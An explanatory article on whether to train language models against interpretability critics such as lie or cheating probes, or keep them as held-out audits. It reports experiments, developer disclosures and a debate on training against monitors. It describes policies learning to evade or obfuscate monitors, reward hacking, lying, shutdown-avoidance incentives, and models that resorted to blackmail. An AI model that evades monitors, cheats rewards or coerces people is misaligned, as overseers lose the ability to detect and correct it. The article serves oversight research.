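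This result comes from one task, one training algorithm and one model of half a billion parameters, with a very weak KL penalty and a single run from each starting point. It is also an extreme use of a critic, since nothing else in the reward favoured correct answers. When the students instead multiplied the probe score by the checker's score, a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1 and accuracy did not collapse. Accuracy was 2.8 points higher than with training on the checker alone, though that gain could be due to chance.

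Even a mild use of the probe changed the policy's style. In another run, the checker supplied the reward, and the probe only chose which four of eight rollouts counted towards the update. Accuracy hardly changed, but the average number of answers per rollout halved, from 1.83 to 0.91. An average of 0.91 means that at least 9% of rollouts contained no answer.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also report that training turned the probe's direction into a partial cause of correct answers, but the evidence is thin. After the first run, at one of three strengths tested, accuracy was 25.3% when the direction was added to the activations and 17.0% when a random direction was added. Accuracy was 23.7% with no addition, so most of the gap came from the random direction lowering accuracy.

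### Checks during a run

The most useful check is a measurement of the behaviour that is independent of the critic and its labels. The Countdown checker provided this for the students. In other settings, the measurement could come from hidden tests, expert review, or a staged situation where the truth is known. It should not come from the grader that labelled the critic's training data, since the grader and the critic would share mistakes.

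A held-out critic takes fewer resources to run and can cover every rollout, but it has to differ from the training critic in more than its random seed. A second Countdown probe fitted to the same solutions would probably have rewarded the same tidy style. Fitting the held-out critic to labels from different prompts and another source helps more than having it read a different layer. Its score also becomes less reliable if developers keep adjusting training to improve it. If they try 20 equally good variants of a run and the held-out measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the highest-scoring variant will seem about 3.7 points better than average by chance.

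When training ends, developers can fit new critics to the final model's activations. If the old critic's AUC has dropped to 0.6 and a new one reaches 0.95, the model's representation of the property has changed but is still readable. Similarly, after Wehner and Fritz trained against one toxicity probe, a new probe could still detect toxicity. If several kinds of new critic all do badly, the final model may no longer represent the property in a usable form. This check needs positive examples, and a policy that lies in only five of 10,000 rollouts gives a new probe almost nothing to learn from, so developers would have to write prompts that bring out more lies.

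A KL budget stops training once the policy has moved a set distance from its starting point. It is easy to compute and needs no labels, but the same amount of movement can do different amounts of damage. A budget of 0.10 would have ended the first Countdown run at step 30, after the policy had lost about five points of accuracy. In the second run, the policy had lost eleven points, more than a third of its accuracy, by the time the KL divergence reached 0.15. Like a KL penalty, a budget doesn't directly limit changes in the activations.

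These measurements only help if developers act on them, and during an expensive run it is easy to keep waiting for one more. Developers can guard against this by writing down a stopping rule beforehand, such as stopping when the critic score has improved by at least 0.1 since the start but the measured behaviour hasn't improved. In the first Countdown run, this rule would have let training continue at step 20, when accuracy was slightly up, and ended it at step 30. In the second run it would have ended training at step 20, which was already late, so the first checks should come early. The rule was chosen after seeing these results, so its fit to them is weak evidence that it would work on other runs.

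The rule also has to allow for noise. With 1,000 rollouts at the start, 1,000 at each check and accuracy near 57%, the standard error of a difference is

√(2 × 0.57 × 0.43 / 1,000) ≈ 2.2 points

If developers plan ten checks and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, each check can have only about a 0.5% chance of one. That puts the alarm threshold at a drop of 2.58 standard errors, or 5.7 points. Using the same prompts each time would usually reduce the noise and allow a smaller threshold.

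After stopping training, developers should go back to a checkpoint from before the measurements diverged, because the policy has already learned something unwanted by the time they stop.

### Reading the checks together

No single measurement identifies the fault, but combinations of them narrow it down. The table again assumes a critic of lying.

| Training critic's score | Held-out critic's score | Measured lying | Likely explanation | Next step |
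|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Falls | Training works as intended | Check usefulness, then continue |
| Falls | Stays high | Unchanged | The policy satisfies only the training critic | Stop, go back, and fit a new critic |
| Falls | Falls | Unchanged | The two critics share a fault, such as a preference for a style | Stop, and find labels from another source |
| Rises | Unchanged | Unchanged | Drift, or false alarms on new text | Label a sample of flagged rollouts |
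| Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls | The critics respond to something that accompanies lying, such as its subject | Break the scores down by subject |
| Falls | Falls | Falls, along with task success | Excess caution | Lower the penalty or add easier tasks |

Developers should always stop a run when the critic's score falls but the model's behaviour doesn't change. The cause might be innocent drift or pressure from the reward, but either way the score no longer measures what they want to reduce. Fitting a new critic to the current policy then helps to tell these causes apart. If the new critic detects the lies easily, and the old one also misclassifies stored answers that the reward gave the policy no incentive to disguise, drift is the simpler explanation. If the old critic still classifies the stored answers well and fails only on the policy's new lies, pressure from the reward is more likely.

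The case in the third row is the hardest to notice because the two critics agree. Only the independent measurement reveals the problem, so a large collection of probes can't replace it.

### Selecting models instead of training them

Developers can also keep a critic out of training and use it only to accept or reject finished models. The AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott illustrates the difference with a numerical example. In it, developers have a list of training ideas, and a randomly chosen idea has a 10% chance of producing an aligned model, one that pursues what they intended. A test for alignment correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones.

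| Out of 100 models | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 aligned | 9 | 1 |
| 90 misaligned | 9 | 81 |

If developers train a model from a random idea, discard it if it fails, and repeat until one passes, the model they keep has a 9 in 18 (50%) chance of being aligned. Since 18% of models pass, finding one that passes takes between five and six runs on average.

Now suppose the developers add a term to the loss that penalizes failing the test. In this example, a small change in weights is enough to make any failing misaligned model pass while staying misaligned, and training finds that change. Nearly all models then pass, but about 10% of them are aligned, so passing gives developers no evidence of alignment.

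That result rests on the assumption that training always takes the shortcut. Suppose instead that it makes a fraction f of the 81 failing misaligned models truly aligned and teaches the rest only to pass. The share of aligned models is then

(10 + 81f)/100

With f at 0.2 the share is 26%, which is better than ignoring the test but worse than selecting with it. Training does better than selection once f exceeds about 0.49. For single behaviours f can clearly be well above zero, because several of the critics of cheating did make policies cheat less, but alignment as a whole is a much broader target. Developers who can do only one run may still prefer 26% to using a test that will most likely lead them to discard the model.

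Selection also has limits. If 1% of models are aligned, and an aligned model is twice as likely to pass a test as a misaligned one, choosing a model that passes raises the chance that it is aligned from 1% to about 2%. Seven independent tests, each passing 90% of aligned models and 45% of misaligned ones, would raise that chance to 56%, but developers would need about 118 runs on average to find a model that passed them all. Tests built from the same model's activations are also unlikely to be independent.

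The ideas on the list may not be independent either. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy and every idea works, and a 90% chance that it is hard and none does. Developers who keep going until a model passes will always get one in the end, but it will be aligned only 10% of the time, so the repeated testing doesn't improve their odds. A single failed test, however, lowers the chance that the ideas work from 10% to about 1%, and the sensible response is to look for better ideas.

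Another reply questions the sharp line between training and testing. All training already uses proxies. Human ratings, unit tests and examples of good conduct each correlate with alignment to some degree, so a model trained without the critic is no pure sample that the critic would contaminate. On this view, developers should ask how a proxy affects two quantities at once:

odds of alignment after a pass = (pass rate if aligned / pass rate if misaligned) × odds before the test

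Training on one critic may make a model more likely to be aligned, but it may also weaken the test used afterward. Suppose training raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 26%, as above, and developers keep a second test for the end. If that test is still nine times as likely to pass an aligned model as a misaligned one, a model that passes has a 76% chance of being aligned. If training has lowered that ratio to two, the chance is 42%, which is worse than the 50% from selection alone. Training does better than selection alone only if the ratio stays above about 2.8. Whether it does depends on how much training on one internal signal damages the others.

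### Whether to keep internal states for audits

Eliezer Yudkowsky warns that optimising against an interpreted thought also optimises against interpretability, and he assumes that the damage is large. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) extends the warning to monitoring in general, arguing that a developer who uses monitoring results as anything more than an emergency alarm will optimise for obfuscation. Read strictly, this covers even a developer who responds to a flag by repairing the faulty task that caused it. Such a repair must apply far less pressure than a penalty on every rollout, and Mowshowitz doesn't say how much pressure is too much.

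Goodfire became the focus of this dispute because it develops such methods as a business. Some opponents fear that it will, for a fee, help the largest developers train on model internals, and so undermine tools that everyone needs for auditing. They argue that developers who train only on outputs can still look for hidden misconduct in the written reasoning, and then in the activations. If developers train on the activations and the signs of misconduct disappear, they have nothing further to inspect. One opponent also expects companies to adopt any useful method until somebody proves that it hides misconduct, and thinks the burden of proof should be reversed.

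Neel Nanda doubts that selling training methods to frontier developers is Goodfire's main plan, and thinks the research should go ahead either way. Some goals may be much easier to specify in terms of a model's internals, such as acting for the right reason and not only because it knows someone is watching. Nanda sees no principle that makes training on behaviour acceptable but training on internals unacceptable, and thinks experiments are needed to show whether one is more harmful.

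Nanda also questions how much there is to protect, arguing that no existing lie detector deserves trust and that the interpretability results in recent system cards are still experimental. That weakens the case for an absolute ban today, but in a few years auditors may depend on a tool that is unreliable now, provided training hasn't ruined it.

Nanda's comparison with reward models is less convincing. Developers have long trained on reward models, which also end in a kind of probe, without obvious harm to interpretability. But an ordinary reward model receives only the policy's text, so the comparison supports critics that read a frozen copy and is only weak evidence about those that read the live policy.

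Nanda would also distinguish between training purposes. Training a model to write tidier code, or to suit a user's language and culture, seems unlikely to impair a lie detector, but training against reward hacking might, because cheating and deception may share representations.

A critic that is accurate at the start can delay the spread of cheating but may not prevent it. Suppose 16 of 32 rollouts cheat and a probe catches 95% of the cheats. On average, fewer than one cheat goes unflagged, alongside 16 honest rollouts, so the first updates mainly reinforce honesty. But the missed cheats may earn more reward. If their numbers grew by half relative to honest rollouts at every round, they would go from about one in 20 unflagged rollouts to a majority after eight rounds. The length of the delay depends on the reward for cheating and on how often honest attempts succeed.

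Others hold that the risk depends on how deep a feature the critic reads. A feature is deep if the model relies on it for its own reasoning, so that encoding it differently would hurt performance. Training should favour good behaviour when a policy would lose more reward by changing the representation than by behaving well. A linear probe for attempts to avoid shutdown would be unlikely to work, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so the policy would lose a lot of reward by behaving well, and it could probably shift a single direction with little loss. A critic would be more likely to work if it read something central to the model's reasoning and steered the model away from an unnecessary bad habit early in training.

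Nobody can yet measure k directly, but tests that separate cause from correlation give a rough indication. The Countdown probe is consistent with this account, though it is only one case. Before the students trained on the probe, pushing activations along its direction affected accuracy no more than pushing them along a random one, so the model apparently didn't depend on that direction.

### What developers report

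Anthropic has chosen to keep internals for audits. In its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, the company stated that it does not train against monitoring based on activations or on chains of thought (the reasoning that a model writes before it answers), with two exceptions, both involving chains of thought. Filters with access to this reasoning had screened some of the training examples taken from earlier models, and a technical error had exposed it to the code that computes rewards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model includes a section on monitoring internal activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning. So by its own account, the company reads activations from training but does not reward the model for changing them.

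Anthropic describes a procedure for acting on what its monitors find without making them less reliable. It treats monitoring during training, audits and monitoring after release as a test set, which nobody trains on or tunes against. When one of them reveals a problem, staff build a simple, fixed evaluation that reproduces it and use that to compare remedies. The training data for the remedy comes from a third source, different from both the test set and the evaluation. The company says it applies a remedy for subtle problems only once it understands the cause. Its work on models that resorted to blackmail took several months, and it has left some behaviour alone, such as unprompted whistleblowing, because it hasn't done the work needed to understand it. This procedure is much less direct than training on a critic, but the monitors still influence which models the company produces, so a weaker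 version of Mowshowitz's objection applies.

The technical error shows how easily a signal that developers meant to withhold can leak into training. Anthropic estimated in April that the error affected about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos Preview, in computer use, office work and some science tasks. The company's August risk report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, gives 5.1% for that model, 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.7, and 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz treats these figures as lower bounds because Anthropic had more than once believed it had removed almost every leak and then found others. The company thinks the exposure made Mythos Preview's reasoning harder to monitor.

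According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the same error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing, and a smaller error had already exposed reasoning in Opus 4.6. Graders in some of OpenAI's recent training runs could also see the policy's reasoning, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI discovered this when it built an automatic system to detect such cases and scanned its past runs.

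Those leaks involved text, but the same kind of mistake could let a held-out critic's score affect the reward. Developers can scan for it as OpenAI did, or test for it directly by replacing the held-out scores with random numbers and checking that no reward changes.
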